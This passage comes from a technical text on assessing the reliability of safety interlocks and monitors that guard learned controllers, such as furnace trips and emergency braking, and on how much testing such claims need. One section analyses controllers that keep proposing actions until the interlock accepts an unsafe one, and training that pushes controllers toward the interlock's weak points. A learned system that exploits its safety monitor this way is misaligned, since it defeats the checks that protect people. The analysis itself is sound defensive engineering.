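The covariance is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative when demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, which makes the pair more reliable than it would be if the two failed independently. Littlewood and Miller once found a negative covariance in data from an experiment with deliberately seeded errors. Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived, and note that finding it took 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other. They see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

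The formula also holds for two finished programs. For each program, θ is then 1 on the demands it mishandles and 0 on all others, and the only uncertainty is which demand comes next. The covariance depends on both programs, so replacing one with another that has the same pfd can still change how often both fail.

### A controller and its interlock

An interlock is usually much simpler than the controller and doesn't repeat its work. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, extended the difficulty models to this kind of arrangement, in which a "primary" component does the work and a "checker" looks for its errors. They found that the checker is no easier to assess than a second version, although they noticed that engineers who argue fiercely about N-version programming tend to accept checking programs as obvious good practice.

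The checker's failure probability depends on the primary because the primary's output is part of the checker's input. In their example, the primary calculates sin(x) for x between 0 and π/2, and one of the checker's rules is that the answer must never exceed 1. The same rule can work well for one faulty primary and fail for another, even if both go wrong equally often. If one returns 1.2 whenever it goes wrong, the rule catches every error and its coverage is 100%. If the other returns 0.3 where the answer should be 0.9, the rule catches nothing.

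The same dependence can be written as a covariance. Let f(x) be the probability that the controller makes a dangerous error in situation x, and C(x) the probability that the interlock catches an error made there. Then

P(uncaught error) = P(error) × (1 − average of C) − Cov(f, C).

The average of C weights each situation by how often it occurs, regardless of how often the controller errs in it. Suppose the furnace spends 10% of its time starting up, when temperatures rise quickly. The trip catches 90% of the dangerous errors made during start-up and all of those made during steady running, so the average of C is 99%. If the controller makes a dangerous error in one ten-minute period in 1,000, multiplying that rate by the remaining 1% gives an uncaught error in one period in 100,000. But the true figure is one in 10,000 if all the errors happen during start-up, and zero if they all happen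 during steady running. An engineer who doesn't know in which situations the controller errs can't tell whether the product is too high or too low.

Popov and Strigini conclude that coverage can't be defined without naming a primary, or a population of possible primaries. Changing the primary can in principle move coverage to any value between 0 and 1, though they consider the extremes unlikely. The measures in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), a more recent paper on monitors for neural networks, also depend on the network being guarded. "Safety gain" compares the monitored network with the same network unmonitored, and "residual hazard" compares the monitored network with a perfect one.

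This limits what engineers can learn from fault injection, in which they deliberately break the controller and count how many of the resulting errors the interlock catches. Popov and Strigini accept this as a measure of coverage for errors caused by cosmic rays, because a stronger dose of the same kind of radiation produces the same mix of errors faster. They don't accept it for design faults, because there is no reason to expect the invented faults to resemble the real ones. A trip that stops every random burst of fuel commands may do much worse against a trained controller's mistakes. Fault injection is still a good way to find bugs in the interlock.

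### Easy and hard hazards

Suppose an emergency braking system guards a learned driving controller that creates two kinds of hazard. The interlock misses 1% of easy hazards, such as drifting slowly towards a parked car, and 50% of hard ones, such as passing a blind corner too fast. The table gives invented figures per million kilometres for three versions of the controller.

| Controller | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | All hazards | Accidents with the interlock | Coverage |
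|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 5.9 | 94% |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 5.1 | 75% |
| 3 | 5 | 14 | 19 | 7.05 | 63% |

For controller 1, the accidents are 90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.5, or 5.9, so the interlock's pfd is 0.059 when it guards that controller. Controller 2 has 5.1 accidents, whereas an engineer who treated 0.059 as a property of the interlock would expect 20 × 0.059, or about 1.2. Retraining has removed 80% of the hazards but only 14% of the accidents, because the interlock would have caught almost all of the removed hazards anyway.

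Assuming that every unguarded hazard leads to an accident, controller 3 is the safest of the three without an interlock but the most dangerous with one. It creates five fewer easy hazards than controller 2, which prevents 0.05 accidents, but four more hard ones, which add 2. One additional hard hazard offsets the removal of 50 easy ones.

A change in coverage doesn't by itself show whether safety has improved or worsened. Controller 2 has lower coverage than controller 1 but fewer accidents, and a controller can raise coverage just by creating more hazards that are easy to catch. In a driving simulation described in a later section, coverage changed with the controller.

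A general rule follows from writing the accidents as a sum. If kind k occurs d_k times per million kilometres and the interlock misses a fraction p_k of it, then retraining changes the accident rate by

Σ p_k × (change in d_k).

The interlock is fixed, so its failure probability p_k for each kind of hazard k stays the same. However far the coverage falls, the accident rate can rise only if the controller creates more of some hazard that the interlock sometimes misses. If the total number of hazards has not grown, the interlock must also handle that hazard worse than the ones that became rarer.

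Popov and Strigini similarly conclude that a bug fix is certain to help only if it corrects some failures without causing new ones. Otherwise, it may replace failures the checker catches with ones it misses. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in many situations at once, so an engineer has to check for new failures.

The rule requires counting each kind of hazard separately, with kinds narrow enough for p_k to stay constant. "Passing a blind corner too fast" may be too broad. If controller 1 enters the corner at 40 kilometres per hour and controller 3 at 60, the interlock may miss more than half of controller 3's hard hazards, and even the estimate of 7.05 accidents would be too low. The definition of each kind should therefore include the speed and distance when the interlock has to act.

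### Controllers that search for an accepted action

In the cases so far, the controller's mistakes have coincided with the interlock's weak points by chance. The way a controller works can also lead it to those weak points. Some planners, for example, respond to each refusal by proposing another action until the interlock accepts one.

Suppose an interlock wrongly accepts an unsafe proposal with probability 10⁻³, independently each time. If the controller submits up to 1,000 unsafe proposals and carries out the first one accepted, the probability that an unsafe action gets through is

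1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 = 0.63.

The check is working as specified, but the 10⁻³ failure probability applies to one proposal, and the machine is exposed to the whole series. With a weaker check, the effect appears after far fewer proposals. In a draft mathematical analysis, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate that a 5% error rate per proposal gives a 40% chance of at least one error after ten independent unsafe proposals and a 92% chance after 50. How fast the risk grows depends on how the errors are related. If the interlock's errors on different proposals never coincide, the risk can reach k times the single-proposal figure after k proposals, up to a maximum of 1. If one cause, such as a bad distance reading, makes all the checks wrong together, further proposals add no risk.

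Training can have a similar effect without any retrying. Suppose developers train controller 1 with the interlock in place and penalise every intervention. The interlock intervenes in 99% of the easy hazards but only half of the hard ones. If training removes exactly those shares, 0.9 easy hazards and 5 hard ones remain. Accidents fall from 5.9 to 2.5 per million kilometres, but coverage drops from 94% to 57%. The danger is greater when an unsafe action also earns a reward, as fast cornering would if the developers reward short journeys. Training then favours the fast corners that the interlock fails to stop, and hard hazards may become more frequent.

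A deterministic interlock always returns the same answer for the same measurements and action, so resubmitting a refused action achieves nothing. A controller that varies its proposals can still search for an unsafe action that the interlock accepts. If there is one in the current state, a persistent enough search will find it; if there are none, repeated attempts are harmless. The interlock's reliability against such a search therefore depends on whether it accepts any unsafe action in that state, not on its error rate for a typical proposal.

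Wan and colleagues prove that this is the right condition for any action generator, their term for whatever proposes the actions. The interlock must first compute the whole set of actions it will allow. For the worst possible generator, the probability of carrying out an unsafe proposal then equals the probability that the set contains at least one unsafe action. Their worst case is extreme: it covers generators that know the machine's true state, inspect the allowed set and deliberately choose the most harmful action in it. The chance of harm over a whole period of operation satisfies

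P(harm) ≤ Γ + Σ εₜ + η.

Here Γ is the chance that the machine's true state ever lies outside the range that the interlock infers from its sensors. At each step t, εₜ is the chance that the interlock's calculation allows an action that is unsafe somewhere in that range. η is the risk left over in the design argument, such as the risk that the backup controller can't always recover. None of the three terms depends on the generator, so developers can retrain or replace it without changing the bound.

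A deterministic calculation that always checks the full range has εₜ = 0, so the bound reduces to Γ + η. At ten decisions a second, a randomised check with εₜ of even one in a million adds as much as 0.036 to the bound every hour. The Simplex switch and the constraint-based filter described earlier are special cases of this scheme, provided that they have exact information about the machine's state and a correct model of the machine.

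This is consistent with Popov and Strigini. The actual accident rate still depends on the controller, and Wan and colleagues give only a ceiling that no controller can exceed. The ceiling holds only if the controller has no other route to the motors or valves and can't bypass the check through what it reports, as it could if the interlock skipped the calculation whenever the controller reported high confidence. The figure for Γ must also hold whatever the controller does, so engineers can't simply calibrate it on journeys driven by an earlier version.

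Sensors set another limit. Suppose an action is safe in one state and unsafe in another, and let δ measure how well the interlock's measurements can tell the two states apart, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. If α is the chance of allowing an unsafe action in the second state and β the chance of refusing the safe action in the first, Wan and colleagues show that

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

In the furnace with both sensors in the roof, the readings may be the same whether or not a wall is overheating, in which case δ is zero. A trip that lets the controller keep firing in 95% of the safe cases must then also let it keep firing in at least 95% of the dangerous ones. Adding a sensor in the wall can help distinguish the two cases, which better logic can't do with the roof readings alone.

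A design fault in the interlock undermines the ceiling in another way. If a programmer gets the braking formula wrong, the allowed set may contain unsafe actions in the same situations every day. The worst possible controller will always choose them, even if the fault would rarely matter in ordinary driving. A ceiling that holds for every controller must therefore include the probability that the interlock contains any such fault. This is the interlock's probability of imperfection, and retraining the controller cannot change it.

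## Arguing that a simple interlock has no design faults

In work that began with a nuclear reactor, Littlewood and Rushby showed how an assessor can use one component's probability of imperfection to put an upper bound on the failure probability of a whole system (*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, 2011).

### The two protection systems at Sizewell B

Littlewood and Rushby discuss Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose protection system one of them helped assess in the early 1990s. The reactor has two protection systems, and either can shut it down. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it tests its own hardware and manages its own backup components. The assessors did not think anyone could plausibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so they required the primary system to have a probability of failure on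 demand (pfd) no worse than 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that its designers might have been able to claim that it had no design faults. A regulator would be unlikely to accept that claim as certain, but might accept it as probable.

A channel counts as perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however many demands it meets. This is a weaker condition than correctness, because a perfect channel can still get an unimportant detail of its requirements wrong. The probability of imperfection, p_B, is defined over all the designs that the same development process could have produced for the same problem. It is the chance that a design drawn from that collection contains a fault that could cause a critical failure. It excludes random hardware failures, which an engineer has to add separately.

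### Why the two numbers can be multiplied

Let p_A be the pfd of the complex channel. When a demand arrives, there are four possibilities:

| Complex channel | Simple channel | Does the system fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Perfect | No |
| Works | Imperfect | No, because one working channel is enough |
| Fails | Perfect | No |
| Fails | Imperfect | Possibly |

Only the last row can lead to a system failure. An imperfect channel would still handle many demands, but Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complex channel does. Then

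system pfd ≤ P(complex channel fails and simple channel is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

The last step can treat the two events as independent because imperfection is a property of the whole design and is the same on every demand. Knowing that the simple channel has a fault somewhere therefore doesn't help predict whether the next demand will defeat the complex channel. Two failures on the same demand would not be independent, because of the covariance described earlier, in which hard demands tend to defeat both channels.

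Suppose a development process produces 100 simple channels, of which one is imperfect, and the complex channel fails on one demand in 1,000. The system never fails if the complex channel is paired with one of the 99 perfect channels, and it fails on at most one demand in 1,000 if the pairing is with the imperfect one. The average over all 100 pairings is at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or one failure in 100,000 demands. Correlated failures can't raise this figure, because the calculation already covers the worst case, in which the imperfect channel fails whenever the complex one does.

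The bound may, however, be much too high. If the imperfect channel's fault affects only one demand in 10,000, the true average is at most 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the bound.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe the licensing of a protection system that needed a pfd of 10⁻⁶. Its engineers claimed pfds of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² for the two channels and multiplied them. They argued that both claims were so cautious that the product would still be safe to use if the channels' failures were modestly correlated. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that nobody can tell whether the caution in the two claims is enough to offset the optimism of assuming independent failures. The engineers could have multiplied without this difficulty if the 10⁻² had been a cautious estimate of the second channel's probability of imperfection.

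### Shared causes and shared doubts

An assessor doesn't know p_A or p_B exactly, and doubts about one may go with doubts about the other. If the complex channel fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, and then trust the simple channel less as well. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for such a link is something the channels share, such as their safety requirements or a common mechanism. They therefore set aside a probability C that a shared fault makes both channels useless, and treat the remaining doubts as independent:

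system pfd ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

With C at 10⁻⁵, p_A at 10⁻³ and p_B at 10⁻², the result is about 2×10⁻⁵. Half of it comes from C, so improving the channels further soon has little effect. A second worked example, in *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, lowers p_B for the simple channel tenfold, to 10⁻³, but the total only falls to 1.1×10⁻⁵. If both p_A and p_B were 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵.

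The value of C therefore largely determines the answer, and choosing it is a matter of judgement. Littlewood and Rushby think an assessor could plausibly put the chance of an actual shared fault as low as 10⁻⁷. They set C at 10⁻⁵, based on the limits that regulators set on such claims, so that it also covers any correlation between the assessor's doubts. They admit that this mixes two different things. It may mean that engineers should be sceptical of claims far below 10⁻⁵, or only that the method is too crude for systems that need such low claims.

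Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, avoid choosing C by multiplying the claimed bounds and adding the doubts about them. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴. The product p_A × p_B can exceed 10⁻⁸ only if at least one of those beliefs is wrong. The chance of that is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, however closely the two doubts are linked. The assessor can therefore be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸.

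The remaining 15% matters because the rule puts no limit on how bad the system is if a belief is wrong. In the worst case, there is a 5% chance that both beliefs are wrong and the system fails on every demand, so the pfd averaged over the assessor's uncertainty is about 0.05. Littlewood and Povyakalo find that the assessor can lower this worst-case average by ruling out extreme values. If the assessor is certain that p_A is no worse than 10⁻³ and p_B no worse than 0.1, it falls to about 5.5×10⁻⁶. That may be good enough for many plants, but it is 550 times the headline figure of 10⁻⁸.

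Correlation between an assessor's beliefs matters less when the assessor can describe the whole range of each belief. In one example, independent beliefs would give an average of 2.3×10⁻⁶, and the worst possible correlation raises it only to 3.8×10⁻⁶. However, it is hard to get an assessor to state beliefs in that much detail.

### Evidence for perfection

Simplicity alone doesn't justify a p_B of 10⁻². Only six of the 27 short programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment never failed. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) loosely base an illustration on that result, with a starting probability of imperfection of about 78%. They don't present this figure as typical of real safety systems, whose developers work much more carefully, but from that starting point, additional analysis would have to reduce the probability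 to 10⁻².

For a software channel, the strongest analysis is a formal proof, in which a computer checks that the program meets a mathematical specification in every case. Testing can also support the claim, but a single critical failure refutes it, and Littlewood and Rushby say that the developers would then have to replace the whole channel. They cite Rushby's earlier work, which suggests that thorough verification could justify a p_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴, but concede that assessors have no experience of estimating such probabilities. Their value of 10⁻² is a deliberately cautious guess.

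A proof also shows only that the program meets its specification. If the furnace trip's specification calls for the one-minute average, a program can be proved to compute it correctly and still react too late to fast overheats. The checking tool may be unsound, or the specification may omit something, such as what the trip should do when a sensor returns no reading. The proof still rules out a large class of programming mistakes, but the assessor has to include these other sources of error in p_B or C.

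Littlewood and Rushby propose taking the monitor's specification from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole machine is safe, rather than from the detailed software requirements. They observe that critical software usually meets its detailed requirements, and that the mistakes are often in the requirements themselves. Their example, prompted by the A340 fuel emergency described in a later section, is a monitor that checks whether an aircraft's fuel is properly distributed among its tanks.

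### When the complex part creates the demands

At Sizewell B, the reactor creates the demands and both channels respond to them. An interlock behind a controller differs because the controller's own mistakes cause many of the demands. Littlewood and Rushby analyse this case as a monitored architecture, in which one component runs the machine and a simple monitor raises an alarm when the machine becomes unsafe. A larger system must then respond safely to the alarm.

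They use rates here instead of probabilities per demand, because the controller runs continuously. A dangerous failure to act occurs when the controller makes a dangerous error and the monitor misses it. Let F be the controller's rate of dangerous errors, p₁ the chance that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss one, and M₁ the rate of failures from mechanisms that the two share. By the same reasoning as before,

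rate of failures to act ≤ M₁ + F × p₁.

Suppose the furnace controller makes two dangerous errors a year and p₁ is 0.001. The second term is 0.002 accidents a year. If the controller and the trip share the drifting temperature sensor from the earlier example, M₁ is 0.0044, and the total is 0.0064. More proof work on the trip's logic could remove at most a third of that total, while separate sensors could remove most of the rest. The trip's own hardware failures add to this total.

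The monitor can also act when nothing is wrong. If p₂ is the chance that it has a fault of this kind, G the rate of needless activations if it does, and M₂ the rate from shared mechanisms, then

rate of needless activations ≤ M₂ + G × p₂.

Littlewood and Rushby compare the two kinds of failure by multiplying each rate by its cost and adding the results. If a furnace accident costs £10 million, 0.0064 accidents a year cost £64,000 a year on average. If there is a 1% chance that the trip's logic has a fault that causes a needless shutdown every month, that adds 0.12 shutdowns a year on average. At £20,000 each, these cost £2,400 a year, so the owner should worry mainly about failures to act.

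On an aircraft, a needless activation can be as dangerous as a missed one. Needless activations are also harder to make rare, because a faulty monitor can cause one by itself at any time, whereas a failure to act requires a mistake by the controller as well. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that p₁ could be as high as 10⁻³ and still greatly reduce the risk, while p₂ might have to be about 10⁻⁶ if false alarms have serious consequences. If realistic tests show that G is at most about 10⁻³, a p₂ of about 10⁻³ would be enough.

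In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft treated any reported roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the main flight displays went blank for a while during the recovery.

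The monitor did what its designers had specified, so a proof of its software would not have prevented what happened. The designers' mistake was to treat an implausible roll rate as evidence of a broken connection. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong measure for such a link between a sensor reading and the event it stands for. The link may hold on some occasions and not others, so an engineer has to measure how reliable it is.

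### Retraining behind a perfect interlock

Littlewood and Rushby mention adaptive control only as a subject for future work, but their definition of perfection suits a controller that keeps changing. A perfect interlock handles every demand, so it still works when some kinds of demand become more or less frequent. Retraining the controller therefore changes F but not p₁.

The three driving controllers in the earlier example created 100, 20 and 19 hazards per million kilometres. With an interlock that has a p₁ of 0.001 and no shared mechanisms, their accident rates would be at most 0.1, 0.02 and 0.019 per million kilometres. This ceiling doesn't depend on the mix of hazards, so a version that creates fewer hazards in total always has a lower ceiling.

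Such a ceiling could not apply to the emergency braking system in that example, because its engineers know that it misses half of the hard hazards. The system is certainly imperfect, so p₁ is 1. The argument is useful only for an interlock that might plausibly handle every hazard.

A claim of perfection can also cover a trip's whole working life. A trip with a pfd of 10⁻³ has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 independent demands without a failure. A trip with a 99.9% chance of being perfect has at least a 99.9% chance of getting through any number of demands without a failure caused by a design fault. However, all trips of the same design share the remaining risk. If a manufacturer installs the same trip on 1,000 furnaces, a p₁ of 0.001 means that most likely none of the trips has a design fault, but there is a small chance that they all do.

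The claim still holds after the controller is retrained only if the interlock's limits allow for anything the new controller might do. Suppose heat damages the furnace at 950 degrees, the trip acts at 900, and the shut-off valve takes five seconds to close. If the old controller never heats the furnace faster than 8 degrees per second, the temperature peaks at 940 and the trip appears to have no design fault. A retrained controller that reaches 12 degrees per second would take the furnace to 960. The designers should have based the limit on the fastest heating the burners can produce. If that is 15 degrees per second, the trip has to act at 875 degrees or below.

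The interlock also depends on accurate sensors, because even flawless logic cannot respond to a dangerous temperature that the sensors miss. A retrained controller may move the machine into conditions where the sensors work badly, for instance by shifting the flame towards a part of the furnace that has no sensor. An engineer can include a known rate of misleading readings in M₁, but has to check after retraining that the rate still holds.

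Training can also undermine the multiplication, which requires the controller's error rate to be the same whether or not the interlock is faulty. Suppose developers train the furnace controller with the trip connected and penalise every shutdown. If the trip works perfectly, the controller learns to avoid overheating and makes two dangerous errors a year. If the trip misses fast overheats, training doesn't penalise them, and if they increase output, the controller might make 50 dangerous errors a year. With a p₁ of 0.001, the ceiling should then be 0.05 accidents a year instead of 0.002. Engineers who estimate F by counting shutdowns would miss these extra errors because the faulty trip doesn't respond to them. They need to count dangerous errors another way, or use the highest rate the controller could reach with a faulty trip.

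### Nearly perfect interlocks

An assessor may be reluctant to claim that a channel can never fail, and testing doesn't help much, because a long run without failures could mean either that the channel is perfect or that its pfd is very small. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an assessor starts out believing that at least 90% of the programs from a development process are perfect. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the assessor can put the probability of imperfection at no more than 2.8%. After ten million, the bound is still 2.8%, because in the worst case all the remaining doubt is about faults too rare for the tests to find.

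They therefore replace perfection with quasi-perfection, which means having a pfd no greater than some small number ε. With the same starting beliefs and ε at 10⁻⁶, ten million tests reduce the probability that the channel isn't quasi-perfect to about one in a million. If p_B now stands for that probability, the bound for a two-channel system becomes

system pfd ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B.

The first term isn't multiplied by p_A, because all the rare failures of a quasi-perfect channel might fall on demands that also defeat the complex channel. Zhao and colleagues describe a reactor protection channel that faces about two demands a year for 50 years. An ε of 10⁻⁴ gives it a 99% chance of handling all 100 demands. But with p_A at 10⁻³ and p_B at 10⁻², that ε raises the bound from 10⁻⁵ to 1.1×10⁻⁴. ε would have to be about 10⁻⁶ to make little difference.

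A reviewer of Zhao and colleagues' paper doubted that assessors who face legal consequences would be more willing to state a few confidence levels than a complete set of beliefs. The researchers reply that stating a few levels is considerably easier, and that an assessor who can't do even that should not make a claim. This seems reasonable, although it leaves open how many real interlocks could meet this standard.

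Quasi-perfection has a further drawback for a learned controller because it is a claim about a pfd and so depends on the demand profile, whereas perfection does not. If a fault affects one demand in ten million under the present controller, the interlock easily qualifies as quasi-perfect. A retrained controller could make one demand in a thousand of that kind, and the interlock's pfd would then be 10⁻³. Ten million successful tests on the old controller's demands would not have revealed the problem.

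## How many tests it takes to show a low failure probability

The most direct way to estimate an interlock's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is to present it with demands and count the failures. If the pfd is p and the demands are independent, the interlock handles n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

An interlock with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³ has only a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 demands without a failure, and one with a higher pfd has a smaller chance. So about 3,000 failure-free demands give 95% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³, and about 30,000 give the same confidence that it is below 10⁻⁴.

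In this classical sense, 95% confidence means that a system worse than the bound would pass the test at most 5% of the time, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that this particular interlock has a 95% probability of meeting the bound, because that probability also depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the interlock met the bound.

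A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700 demands to support the 10⁻³ claim, and testers have to choose that plan before they start. If they fix the fault that caused a failure, the interlock is a new design and the count restarts from zero.

At 0.5 real demands a year, a single furnace would take about 6,000 years to produce 3,000 demands, so testers have to simulate or inject them. For example, they can feed the trip's logic unit a simulated temperature history in place of its sensor signal and check that it outputs a shutdown command in time. If each history lasts ten minutes, 3,000 of them take three weeks and 30,000 take about seven months, but testers can shorten this by running several copies of the logic at once.

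The owner needs both these simulations and proof tests. A proof test checks the hardware but doesn't reveal design faults, and repeating it 3,000 times would only repeat one demand. Nor can 3,000 simulated overheats show whether the valve will stick next month.

### What counts as a test

The calculation requires testers to draw demands from the profile the interlock will meet in service. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from testing that hunts for faults, which can put a lot of effort into finding faults that rarely cause failures. It cites a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Passing thousands of deliberately difficult tests is reassuring, but it doesn't give a pfd unless the testers know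 how often each kind of demand occurs in service.

Simulated demands also have to resemble real ones. If the simulator's designers share the belief that the furnace roof is always the hottest point, none of their simulated overheats will start at a wall. If 2% of real overheats start there and the trip misses them all, its pfd is at least 0.02, however many simulated tests it passes.

The demands must be independent too. If testers make 3,000 histories by slightly altering 30 recorded overheats, the histories may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, which support a pfd of only about 0.1.

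For software, *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* adds that a run is a valid trial only if the software starts out ready to respond. It also warns that a hardware failure can hide a software failure. If the valve sticks during a simulated fast overheat, for example, testers may blame the valve and miss that the logic also reacted too late.

Testers also need a reliable way to judge success. For the furnace, they can check whether the temperature would have stayed below 950 degrees. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that success is harder to judge for a vehicle. A safe outcome after the interlock brakes doesn't show that braking was necessary, because braking changed what happened next. Engineers have to reconstruct what the vehicle would have done without the intervention,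 and their answer depends on how they model other road users' reactions.

### Frames and time steps

A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 3,000 frames in under two minutes. Those frames aren't 3,000 independent demands, because the conditions that make a detector miss an obstacle in one frame, such as low sun, are usually still there in the next. If a detector misses 10% of frames, the probability that it misses ten in a row is 10⁻¹⁰ if the misses are independent, but 10% if they are fully dependent, so that it misses either all ten or none.

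*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a system that uses a neural network to detect no-entry signs in images from a taxiing aircraft, so that it can warn a distracted pilot. The system confirms a sign if the network detects one in at least six of 12 images. The probability of failing to confirm a sign must stay below 2×10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

Pai sets the requirements with a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of individual failures into the probability of a dangerous event. Aviation fault trees conventionally include only hardware failures. Pai adds the network's failure to confirm a sign, with a probability based on how often the network meets images that it gets wrong. The calculation treats the 12 images like channels in a vote and allows the network to miss each image with a probability of up to 10%. The chance of missing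 seven or more is 5×10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit, if the misses are independent, but 0.1, or 500 times the limit, if they are fully dependent.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated and uses the independence assumption only to set requirements. Engineers then have to verify the finished system with correlated images. This restriction is sensible, but it makes the 10% figure much less useful, because a network could meet it exactly and still miss every image on one approach in ten. Safety depends on the failure rate per taxi operation, and demonstrating the required rate would take about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign. Pai also calculates that estimating the network's error rate per image closely enough takes at least 26,393 independent images, so consecutive frames from a few approaches wouldn't be enough.

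Salako and Muhammad count each decision by a safety monitor to allow an action or intervene as one trial, however many sensor readings went into it. This avoids the most obvious double counting, but most of these decisions aren't demands, because nothing is wrong when the monitor makes them. In one of their examples, a monitor misses two necessary interventions in 50,000 decisions, or one in 25,000. If only 100 of those decisions called for an intervention, the monitor failed on 2% of demands.

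Successive decisions can still be correlated, so Salako and Muhammad also calculate what happens when an assessor doubts that they are independent. As failure-free decisions accumulate, the lowest confidence that the assessor could justify rises at first but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures may mean only that conditions stayed easy. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives bounds on the pfd for an assessor who can say how likely the tests are to be independent or correlated.

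### What retraining does to the evidence

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. Retraining the controller doesn't change a fixed interlock's software, but it can change the demand profile, which is the mix of situations in which the interlock must act. Earlier tests may then no longer support the claim, because they were drawn from the old profile.

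Let Q(x) be the share of demand x in the old profile and Q′(x) its share in the new one. Suppose no kind of demand has become more than k times as frequent within the profile, so that Q′(x) ≤ kQ(x) for every x. The failure set stays the same because the interlock is fixed. Summing over that set gives

new pfd = Σ Q′(x) ≤ k Σ Q(x) = k × old pfd.

If 3,000 tests supported a pfd below 10⁻³ and k is 10, the same tests now support only a pfd below 10⁻². To keep the 10⁻³ claim through a tenfold change, testers would have had to run 30,000 tests at the start. The pfd can rise by the full factor of ten, as it did in the earlier example where fast overheats became ten times as common.

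Because k compares shares, it can be large even when the number of dangerous events changes little. In the earlier driving example, hard hazards rose from 10 per million kilometres with controller 1 to 14 with controller 3, but their share of all hazards rose from 10% to 74%. This makes k about 7.4 and the bound on the pfd 0.43, compared with an actual value of 0.37. Engineers who only need the accident rate can compare hazard frequencies per kilometre instead. No kind of hazard became more than 1.4 times as frequent, so the accident rate can't exceed 1.4 times controller 1's rate of 5.9 per million kilometres, or about 8.3. The actual rate was 7.05.

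If retraining creates a kind of demand that the old profile didn't contain, Q(x) is zero for that demand, so no value of k is large enough. The old tests then give no bound on the new pfd.

An engineer who knows how common the new kind of demand is can still assume the worst case, that the interlock misses every instance of it. More generally, the pfd can rise by at most the total share of demands that has moved from some kinds to others, called the total variation distance. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, include this distance in their bound on missed alarms for a monitor that watches a learned vision system. They calibrate the monitor on whole independent runs, which avoids the problem of correlated time steps. For a missed-alarm limit of 10⁻³, they would need about 1,000 recorded runs in which the vision system failed.

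Adding the distance to the bound covers new kinds of demand, but it greatly loosens the bound for an interlock with a low pfd. If retraining moves 5% of demands from one kind to another, a demonstrated bound of 0.001 rises to 0.051. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by collecting their calibration runs with the same control scheme and in the same environment as in service. A team using this approach would have to collect new runs each time it retrained its controller.

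### Estimating k

The simplest way to estimate k is to sort the demands from each controller by kind and compare the share of each kind between the two controllers. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) similarly compares how often testers tried each class of case with how often it should occur according to a model of the operating conditions, and uses the two frequencies to re-weight the test results.

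Rare kinds of demand make k hard to estimate. Suppose one kind made up one in 1,000 of the old demands, and engineers want to show that it is no more than twice as common now. Even if it never appears, the 3/p rule with p = 0.002 means they need about 1,500 demands from the new controller. If they can generate that many in a simulator, they may as well test the interlock on them and measure the new pfd directly. Estimating k is more useful when demands are easy to produce but the interlock is hard to test on each one, perhaps because the test uses real valves or brakes.

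Testers can also prepare for retraining by testing each kind of demand equally. Suppose they identify ten kinds and run 3,000 tests of each without a failure. If the interlock failed on more than one in 1,000 demands of even one kind, it would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. They can be 95% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻³ for every mix of those ten kinds. This takes 30,000 tests instead of 3,000, but the result still holds after any retraining that only changes the mix. It no longer holds if the retrained controller makes the demands within one kind harder, for instance by taking the same blind corner faster.

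Separate results for each kind can also be entered directly into the earlier sum for the accident rate. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) uses a similar sum but also weights each critical scenario by the harm it would cause.

### Using what the assessor already believes

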